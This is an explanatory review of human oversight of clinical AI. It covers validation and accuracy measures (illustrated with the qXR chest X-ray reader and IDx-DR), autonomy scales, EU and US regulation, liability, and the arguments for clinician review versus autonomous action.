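# Human oversight of clinical AI: validation, generalisability and public attitudes

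## Clinical AI, validation and the forms of human oversight

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and informs or makes decisions about a patient's diagnosis, risk or treatment. Hospitals use it to pick out suspicious X-rays, to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and to draft notes. Human oversight is whatever people do to catch its mistakes. A doctor may check each result, or a hospital may measure the software's error rate every few months. How much oversight a tool needs depends partly on its accuracy, which can fall when patients, equipment or working habits differ from those in the data it learned from.

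Clinical AI includes several kinds of software. Image readers report findings from scans, slides or photographs. Predictive models use items from the patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms, to estimate the probability of an illness or a future event. One such model, PREDICT, estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer. Large language models (LLMs) learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, so they can summarise a chart, draft a letter or suggest diagnoses. Testers can compare a score or a probability with what happened to the patient, but prose is harder to assess because its errors include omissions and invented details that sound plausible.

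Developers now also build AI agents, which plan a series of steps and operate other software to carry them out. These agents are usually built on LLMs. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found that the evidence on them is still mostly from technical tests and prototypes, with little testing in routine care.

### From training data to the screen

The chest X-ray reader qXR, made by the Mumbai company Qure.ai, is a convenient system to follow because researchers have published on nearly every stage of its life cycle.

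*Deep learning in chest radiography* describes an early version of the system, for which the developers gathered 1,150,084 existing X-rays from centres in India. They used language-processing software to extract findings from the radiologists' written reports, and used those findings as labels. A label such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) therefore recorded what a radiologist had written, which is usually but not always what the patient had. The collection later grew to about 4 million films. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports that roughly 66% of the films used to develop version 3.2 came from India, 20% from Europe and 11% from the United States, and that about 60% came from men.

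During training, a neural network (a program with millions of adjustable numbers) scores a film for each finding. The training procedure compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this with the next film. After enough rounds, the developers stop adjusting the numbers. qXR then gives each new film a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of anything abnormal. If the score passes a threshold, which the manufacturer sets by default, the software also lists the findings it has detected and outlines each one on the image.

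How an AI result reaches the person reading the X-ray depends on the hospital's IT systems. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of qXR in five English hospital trusts. The hospital replaced the patient's identity with a code and sent the film to qXR in the cloud, which returned it to the hospital's image archive with marks and labels. On some days, suspected-abnormal films also triggered a notice on the reporting worklist so that staff could read them first. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer then opened the film, with the marks available, and wrote the report. In *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026), a consultant at a trial hospital said that a reader also weighs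 the patient's age, clinical information and "the whole picture", whereas the tool merely points to a blob.

### Measuring accuracy

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Stratify Normal versus Abnormal Chest X-rays* (Blake, Das and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for the basic measures from a test of qXR at East Kent Hospitals. Two senior radiologists read 993 films, and a film counted as abnormal if either radiologist thought it was.

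Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a test flags. qXR flagged 601 of the 603 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.7%. Specificity is the share of well patients that a test leaves unflagged. qXR left 263 of the 390 normal films unflagged, a specificity of 67.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Of the 728 films qXR flagged, 601 were abnormal, a positive predictive value of 83%.

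Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Six in ten of the East Kent films were abnormal. If only one in ten were abnormal at another clinic, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the software would flag nearly all of the 100 abnormal films in every 1,000, but also about 293 of the 900 normal ones. Only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the software catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem by covering all thresholds. It is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random well one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning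 system used in hundreds of US hospitals, that found an AUROC of 0.63. In 100 random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 63.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack, about 20 of them should have one. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but a doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk would then leave out many people who needed treatment.

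### What each kind of validation can show

Validation means measuring a finished model's performance, so a model can go through a validation study and perform badly. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it "arguably misleading" to describe a model as validated just because somebody has run a validation study.

Internal validation uses data from the same source as the model's development, mainly to correct for the inflated performance a model shows on the patients used to build it. Collins and colleagues show how large this inflation can be, using records of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from 14 items, ten of which were pure noise, and tested each model on the same patients used to build it. With small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full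 data. Holding some patients back for testing, or repeatedly resampling the data, gives a less inflated estimate. Collins and colleagues prefer resampling because holding patients back wastes data. Even a good internal result applies only to patients like those in the original data.

To learn how a model performs on other patients, researchers need external validation, which tests it on patients from a place or source that played no part in building it. The East Kent study did this with stored films, so it could show how well qXR's flags matched two radiologists' opinions at that trust, but not whether those opinions were right or whether anyone's care would improve. Most of its authors worked for Qure.ai. The figures might differ at another hospital, or at East Kent five years later. Collins and colleagues expect such variation and conclude that nobody can prove a model is always valid.

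Prospective validation follows patients as they arrive. It can reveal practical failures that don't show up in a curated archive. When researchers in Glasgow collected X-rays this way, the system could not fetch 59 of them from the server. A randomised prospective study can also measure how the software affects patients. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial covering 93,326 X-rays, switched qXR's prioritisation on or off by day. The median wait for a report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 hours without. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff could see qXR's marks in both groups, so the trial tested the effect of moving X-rays up the queue rather than the effect of using AI at all.

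Local validation tests a model on a hospital's own patients before use there, and again at intervals. It should also test the model on the task the hospital intends it for. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* (Duncan, Dudman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Glasgow team's attempt to use qXR to flag chest X-rays that would make a radiologist urgently suspect cancer. At thresholds the vendor had set for this purpose, qXR flagged 33 of the 77 such X-rays in the test set (43%). The team then used local data to find which of qXR's scores best predicted urgent suspicion, and combined four of them under one threshold. One of the four was the tuberculosis score, which radiologists had left out when choosing features by hand. Sensitivity rose to 83%, but the share of all X-rays flagged also rose, from 11% to 24%.

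The East Kent and Glasgow teams both used qXR version 4.0, but East Kent asked about any abnormality and Glasgow about urgent suspicion of cancer. Because accuracy depends on the question as well as the place, the gap between East Kent's 99.7% and Glasgow's 43% does not show that qXR performed worse in Scotland.

### How much the software may do alone

Accuracy is one half of the matter. The other is what the software's output sets in motion. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a November article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), propose a scale with five levels. Examples from elsewhere in medicine make them concrete:

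- **A0, informational support.** An LLM condenses a long chart for a doctor to read.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** qXR outlines a possible nodule, and the radiologist decides what to report.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** Software prepares a set of orders for tests and drugs, and they go out only when a clinician approves them for that patient.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** Software renews a stable patient's repeat prescription by itself, within fixed limits on drug and dose, and passes everything else to a clinician.
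- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** Software keeps adjusting a ventilator or a drug infusion as the patient's condition changes, and nobody approves the individual adjustments.

The match is inexact in places. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of registered trials, puts self-adjusting pumps and ventilators at level 4 of its own scale, but a pump that follows one fixed rule within a narrow range is arguably closer to Liu and Liu's A3.

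The two most important boundaries are between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, and between A2 and A3, where it becomes an autonomous system. Up to A2, a hospital can rely on case-by-case review, in which a clinician accepts or rejects each output before it affects the patient. From A3 upwards, the output takes effect without a clinician approving that case.

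Liu and Liu assign a level to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. qXR is at A1 when a radiologist reads every film. If a hospital let it issue the report on every film it cleared as normal, with no human reader, the use would move to A3, even if the network and threshold stayed the same. At East Kent, 265 films would then have had no human reader, including two that a radiologist had called abnormal. Stavropoulou and colleagues note that UK rules do not allow AI to act as the sole reader.

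The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu want independent researchers to test whether different people would assign the same system the same level. They also stress that a hospital need not move up the scale, because A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Other scales define their levels differently, so readers learn very little from a claim that a product is "level 3" unless they know which scale it uses. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which has three levels, level 3 means running a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 3 is the first level at which the system moves from giving advice to taking delegated action.

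### Reviewing cases and supervising systems

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes two forms of case-by-case review. In the first, the clinician reaches an initial view before seeing the AI's output. In the second, the clinician has the output from the start, as LungIMPACT's reporters did. In both forms, the reviewer considers one patient at a time and can stop an error before it does harm.

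Supervising a system means watching its results over many patients and deciding whether to keep it, adjust it or switch it off. LungIMPACT did this on an unusual scale. qXR and the human report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 films, 30% of the total, and experienced readers reviewed 26,505 of them. They recommended further action for 4,994. (The trial's abstract gives 6,750, which matches only if the 1,756 unreviewed disagreements are included.) The original reports had not necessarily missed 4,994 problems, since a report and the software may agree about a mass but differ over the size of the heart. The review did show that 5,783 of qXR's 7,089 nodule marks on the disputed films counted as false alarms.

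A radiologist reviewing cases one at a time would notice some false alarms but could not measure how often they occur. In Glasgow, no one could have learned from a single film that the vendor's thresholds missed more than half of the urgent cases. An audit can reveal such error rates, but it comes too late for patients the software has already failed. Hospitals can do both, and for tools such as risk alerts and diagnostic suggestions, Abdelqader and colleagues call for mandatory human review in addition to local validation and continued monitoring. They add that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the tools they have deployed. Agents make case review harder still because, as *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* points out, an agent may carry out a chain of actions over hours or days, whereas an older model produces a single output to check.

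These distinctions lead to three views of oversight. The first is that a clinician must decide every case, whatever the software's test results. The second is that a system that has passed suitable tests may act alone within set limits. The third is that hospitals and regulators should do most of the oversight by testing systems, monitoring them and withdrawing them when they fail. Supporters of these views disagree partly about facts: whether a system stays accurate at a new hospital, what training data and approval tests leave unchecked, whether clinicians catch the AI's errors or defer to it (automation bias), and whether patients do better when clinicians and AI work together. They also disagree about what the public wants, and about how much accuracy, if any, a patient should give up to have a clinician make the decision.

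## The view that a clinician must decide every case

In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (October 2026), Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School take this view, but they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and electronic health records. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that doctors must still decide what to do next and answer for that decision.

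Because of this concession, another good benchmark result would not refute the view. *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing* (Parsons, 2026) cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1 model was right on 78% of complex diagnostic cases. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and has released several stronger models since. If doctors were kept in charge only because they diagnose better, that reason might not hold for long.

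Parsons and Rodman give three other reasons. People tend to combine them in debate, but each has its own weakness, so it helps to consider them separately.

### What the clinician knows and the model does not

Software works from its inputs, and a doctor often knows more. Parsons and Rodman point out that trials and guidelines "skew toward the populations studied", while real patients may have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances, or goals that differ from what the trial measured.

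Suppose software recommends a blood thinner for a man with an irregular heartbeat. His record gives his age, blood pressure and kidney function, but not that he has started falling at home or that the daughter who sorts out his tablets is about to move away. His doctor knows both facts, and either might change the prescription. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", Parsons and Rodman write, "and someone must answer for that deviation."

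This is a good argument about many decisions today, but it depends on the doctor knowing more about the patient than the AI does, and that gap could narrow. An LLM that read the whole chart and interviewed the patient might learn about the falls, which a doctor with ten minutes might not ask about. The argument is also much weaker for narrow tasks, such as checking an X-ray for a collapsed lung, where the daughter's plans don't affect the answer.

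### Someone has to answer for the outcome

The second argument is about accountability. Parsons and Rodman describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision". KevinMD's *AI governance in health care* (2026), an opinion piece for doctors, states more bluntly that "responsibility never transfers to software" and that liability and professional duty don't either. On this view, a tool that quietly shifts decisions away from the clinician hides the risk without reducing it.

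This view combines two claims. The first is that an injured patient should be able to find the person who made the decision, hear the reasons for it and see that person face consequences if the reasons were bad. That requires a human decision-maker, because software cannot lose a licence or feel ashamed.

The other argument concerns how decisions are made before any harm occurs. Parsons and Rodman think that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again will also think about which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

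The claim that someone must be accountable after harm is hard to reject, but it doesn't show that a clinician must decide every case. A hospital can investigate, apologise and pay compensation for a system it chose to run, and a manufacturer can recall one. Someone who thinks this is enough can accept the need for accountability and still let software act alone. The claim that people decide better when they have a stake in the outcome would, if true, support case-by-case review, because an institution does not sit with the patient and choose. But that is an empirical claim about behaviour, and a stake in the outcome can also make decisions worse. Doctors who fear blame sometimes order tests mainly to protect themselves, a habit known as defensive medicine.

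### Weighing risks is not a prediction task

Third, Parsons and Rodman argue that how to manage a patient's care has no single "correct" answer. Deciding means choosing which risks this patient should accept.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts that chemotherapy would raise the chance of surviving five years from 90% to 92% for each of two women with early breast cancer. One wants any gain she can get. The other is a professional pianist, and some of these drugs can damage the nerves in the hands. The right choice may differ between them, even though the forecast is equally true for both. Calibration and AUROC measure the quality of the forecast but not of the choice, because no test set records whether two percentage points were worth it to the patient.

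This argument seems the most durable of the three, because better prediction would not weaken it. The example shows that the patient's values have to enter the decision, but she could tell them to a piece of software, and doctors sometimes guess their patients' wishes wrongly. A defender would answer that many people arrive without settled preferences and work them out in conversation with someone they trust. This is roughly what Parsons and Rodman mean by making hard choices together with patients, though they do not settle whether that someone has to be a doctor.

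The argument from risk also applies only where someone must weigh a trade-off for each patient. Reading a chest X-ray involves a trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms, but a manufacturer or hospital sets the threshold once for everybody, so radiologists don't weigh it again for each film. The arguments from hidden facts and from risk are therefore strongest for treatment decisions and weakest for narrow reading tasks, so the claim that a clinician must decide every case depends on the argument from accountability.

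### What the medical associations have adopted

The strictest wording comes from the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, which the association's general assembly adopted in Porto in October 2025. Its "physician-in-the-loop" principle requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they influence clinical care and to keep final authority over them. Under the statement, final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy "must always lie with the physician".

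The same statement opens with an exception that allows AI to perform independently in "specific, well-defined tasks", "but always under human accountability". The two passages seem to conflict. AI is not performing independently if a physician reviews every output before it shapes care, and without that review a physician may be accountable for something that no physician saw. The delegates may have meant the exception for tasks such as measuring an organ on a scan, where a doctor sees the result later, but the statement gives no examples.

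The American Medical Association (AMA) puts the doctor in charge without quite requiring a signature on each case. At the AMA's 2026 annual meeting, as Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports for the association, delegates voted to lobby for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous tools. Such tools would have to work within the physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", with auditable data on safety and efficacy. A doctor could arguably direct a tool by switching it on for a group of patients. The delegates also asked the AMA to study how states might license autonomous AI, which is an odd thing to study if the answer is that it should never exist. (Utah, whose licensing board has protested, is already piloting autonomous prescribing.)

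The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework from August 2026, leaves similar room. It assigns physicians to handle "balancing competing risks" and to make decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. But it states that it does not aim to preserve every task physicians now perform, and it has them help define "where human oversight remains essential". The association's older policy held that oversight should depend on the risk of harm and benefit.

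The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper in 2026. It advises treating AI output as an input to the doctor's judgment and never as a substitute, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the paper also calls for local governance of AI, with duties of transparency, disclosure and fairness that increase with clinical risk.

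These bodies represent doctors, who have income and status at stake, so their arguments should be checked but not dismissed. Their members' use of AI is also relevant. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a March AMA survey in which 30% of the physicians who used AI used it to create treatment plans, and only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman would hand over diagnosis more readily than treatment, but doctors seem to be starting with treatment, although drafting a plan with AI is not the same as letting it decide.

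### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal statement of human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that EU device law requires an outside body to assess. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is called the deployer.

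The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, begins by requiring providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or do both.

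The provider must then supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance. For a hospital using qXR to flag urgent cancers, the cases missed in Glasgow at the vendor's thresholds would be one such limit.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to the software.
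- Interpret the output correctly. A reader should know, for instance, whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of disease (usually it does not).
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

A further paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

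The lawmakers could have required human confirmation of each diagnostic output, as they did for face matching, but they did not. A doctor must be *able* to override a medical system, but nothing in Article 14 requires a doctor to approve each result. A system might well comply if it acts alone while a trained person monitors its performance and can stop it. Article 14 is therefore weaker support for case-by-case review than its title, "Human oversight", suggests. The duty about automation bias is also weak, because a reviewer can be fully aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

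These duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices either. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the start date is now 2 August 2028, a year later than in the original Act. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) places AI covered by the medical device and diagnostics regulations in the 2028 group.

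A hospital planning for 2028 can't be sure that Article 14, in its present form, will apply to its devices, because the law may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law. The European Parliament's public health committee has now adopted its own version, which RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes as largely retaining the proposal, but the committee's position is not law. Germany's TÜV-Verband, an association of testing bodies whose members have a commercial interest in more testing, objected in early December 2026 to the reform's exemptions from the AI Act.

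### The American test of independent review

US law reaches the reviewing clinician by a different route. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it reads that exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance which is final but not binding. The agency issued one version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the later version, gives the four conditions that software must meet to escape device regulation:

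1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
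4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

Under the first condition, qXR is a device in the US because it analyses images, however carefully a radiologist checks each film. The fourth condition gives the clinician a legal role. If the other three are met, a professional who can check the reasoning takes the place of the regulator who would otherwise have examined the product.

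FDA staff recommend that developers give health professionals four kinds of information: the software's intended use and patients; the inputs it needs; a plain-language account of how they built and tested it; and anything missing or unexpected in the data for the patient at hand. The account of testing should let doctors judge whether the data represent their own patients. Assessing generalisability in this way is a lot to ask of a doctor between appointments, since Collins and colleagues needed a long methods paper to explain it.

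FDA staff also hold that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything and because automation bias grows under pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance put this limit under the third condition, and that moving it does not change the overall approach. The FDA still has not defined "time-critical", but its examples give some idea. A tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight, while one that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can fall outside it.

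The January revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single answer. Strictly, the third condition covers software that offers options, and software that gives a specific directive fails it. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is a tool that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made its changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for a revision of this size, and that its commissioner presented them as cutting unnecessary regulation.

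This arguably weakens the safeguard, because a doctor who sees five options has to think in order to choose, while a doctor who sees only one can simply agree. In either case, the legal test concerns what the software makes possible, so a product can pass even if most doctors never open the page that explains the recommendation. A product that fails the test counts as a device, and the FDA decides what evidence and conditions of use to require, which need not include a doctor's decision in every case.

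### State laws that require a person to act

Some US states go further and require human review. Texas passed two such laws in 2025. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, SB 815 requires an appropriately qualified human to make any insurer's finding that care is not medically necessary. The state's insurance department may audit the algorithms that insurers use. This law covers payment, not diagnosis. The other, SB 1188, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient about it.

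Illinois passed a stricter law in August 2025, but only for mental health care. A licensed therapist there may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, and must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Of the rules in this section, this is the closest to what supporters of case-by-case review want.

### Who is liable when a reviewed output is wrong

In the US, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor fell short of what a reasonable physician would have done in similar circumstances. Courts apply the same standard whether or not the doctor used AI, according to *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, an article from the doctors' network Sermo.

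The standard does not make a doctor liable for every wrong output. Suppose the software misses a tumour and the radiologist signs a normal report. If the tumour was large and obvious, the radiologist will probably lose the case. If it was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it, the patient may lose, even though the software was wrong. A doctor who overrides a correct output faces the same test. As tools improve, patients' lawyers may start to argue that a reasonable physician would have followed the software. A reviewer would then run a legal risk whether they followed the software or overrode it.

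Sermo's article also reports that US law has no doctrine or precedent for placing even part of the fault on an AI system or its developer. That is probably too strong a claim about developers. Patients can sue the maker of a defective device under product-liability law, and a hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence. It remains unsettled how product law treats software whose output a doctor has reviewed. The developer will say that the doctor's decision caused the harm, which is easier to argue when a doctor has reviewed the output.

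The EU is making it easier to bring claims against developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions is also likely to matter under Article 14 of that Act if the system causes harm.

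The World Medical Association wants legal liability to be "shared and proportional" among developers, physicians and healthcare organisations, "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone". Yet its statement also places final responsibility for diagnosis and therapy on the physician. These positions are compatible if professional duty is treated separately from liability for damages, but a court may not make that distinction when deciding whom to hold responsible.

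### The reviewer as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave critics of human review the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that height had to take over in a confusing situation. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

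A reviewing clinician can be in a similar position. The hospital chooses the software and sets the pace of work, and the developer sets the threshold. Most outputs are right, and a wrong one may look exactly like the others. The clinician signs hundreds of them, and when one harms a patient, the court asks what a reasonable physician would have noticed. If review works this way, it reverses the accountability argument, because the clinician answers for a decision he or she did not make.

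Parsons and Rodman themselves give the best reply to this objection. They write that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who clicks "accept" 300 times in a shift does not meet that condition. On their view, a hospital that arranges work this way has already handed the decision to the software and kept the doctor on for appearances. The objection therefore counts against nominal review, which a consistent supporter of their view should also oppose.

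Supporters then have to explain what makes review meaningful, and the World Medical Association's statement gives part of the answer. Doctors should be able to question and override the output. They should maintain their unaided skills through regular practice, including simulations, of the kind the pilots of flight 447 lacked. No authority should make the use of AI a condition of a doctor's licence or pay. Developers and hospitals should carry their share of the liability, so that a doctor's signature does not cancel theirs. Removing the reviewer would not by itself make developers and hospitals liable. While the law on developers remains unsettled, a patient harmed by an autonomous system might find it harder to hold anyone responsible.

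The reply works as a defence of the principle, but a clinician who reasons about each case needs about as much time as before, and hospitals often buy the software to save time. In LungIMPACT, staff still wrote the report on every film. A health service with enough radiologists can work this way. One with a backlog of unread scans has to consider the patients who wait. It also needs to know how often a reviewer with enough time catches the error, which experiments can measure.

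## The view that a tested system may act alone within limits

Supporters of limited autonomy argue that requiring a clinician's check makes patients wait, and that once software has passed a suitable test for a narrow task, this delay can do more harm than the check prevents. They usually propose that the software handle one repetitive task for a defined group of patients and pass everything else to a human.

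Two American examples are IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, and a pilot programme in Utah that renews prescriptions. Both were tested, but in very different ways.

### The case for acting without a clinician

Clinicians are scarce in many places. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The Utah Department of Commerce says shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care.

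Delay can also harm patients. The memo cites an estimate of 125,000 US deaths a year among people who don't take their medicines as prescribed. That figure covers every reason for not taking them, including side effects and forgetfulness, and quicker renewals help only people whose prescription has run out. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, whose company sells the renewals, attributes about 30% of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, but that share includes people who can't afford the drug.

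The argument also depends on how much a doctor's review would add. Suppose software handles 1,000 prescription renewals and gets ten wrong, and a doctor who spends two minutes on each one catches half of the errors. The doctor works 33 hours to stop five mistakes, or nearly seven hours per mistake. Those hours would do more good in a clinic if the typical mistake is an unneeded month of hay fever tablets, but the review may be worthwhile if it is a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer. The argument therefore holds only if errors are rare and their consequences are mild.

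The argument also depends on comparing the system fairly with current practice. According to the memo, a covering clinician in an ordinary practice often clears renewal requests from a queue with little attention to recent tests, although national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited. A hurried approval is a lower standard to match than a careful consultation. Utah pharmacists can also already dispense an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without asking the prescriber.

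Finally, the software can pass hard cases to a human, which is called escalation. *The case for delegated AI autonomy* applies the same idea to tissue slides, where software would act alone only on cases that meet set criteria. Escalation works when the software can detect hard cases, but a patient who forgets to mention a new diagnosis may look like an easy one.

Some people who make these arguments have no product to sell. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the pilot would show where AI can work responsibly in "low-risk interactions in medicine". She and Zach Boyd, who directs the state AI office that runs the pilot, have a stake in its success, though not a commercial one. The Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank, supplies the template for many state bills that would license AI medical services. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready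 to take over your prescriptions?*, for the Associated Press, that the institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded the software company Palantir.

Two academics accept part of the case. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on a state advisory group, considers most of the drugs in the pilot low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She also warns that permission for one use can quickly extend to many. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for licensing doctors. The sellers include Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, who founded the prescription company Doctronic, and Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company behind IDx-DR.

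### IDx-DR and its trial

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight. Treatment works best before then, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, which many patients miss. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to screen for the disease in primary care clinics. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore.

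A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye and retakes any that the software rejects for poor quality. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient should have another test in 12 months. A specialist therefore examines the people with positive results, provided they attend, but nobody checks the negative results.

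For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of every patient, which an independent centre in Wisconsin graded to decide who had retinopathy. The researchers set targets in advance for sensitivity (above 85%) and specificity (above 82.5%).

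The researchers had both a software result and a grade from the Wisconsin centre for 819 patients. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The published paper's figures of 87.2% and 90.7% are corrected for the deliberate recruitment of extra high-risk patients. The software could not produce a result for about 4% of patients whose detailed images the centre could grade.

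IDx-DR met its targets, but about one in eight people with disease that warranted referral got the all-clear. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so for many of them the mistake would mean a year's delay, until the next test. The consequences could be far worse if they took the result as a reason not to come back. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure may be below the 85% target. No doctors read the same photographs for comparison, so the trial cannot show whether the software does better or worse than a specialist. IDx paid for the trial, but the Wisconsin centre decided who had the disease.

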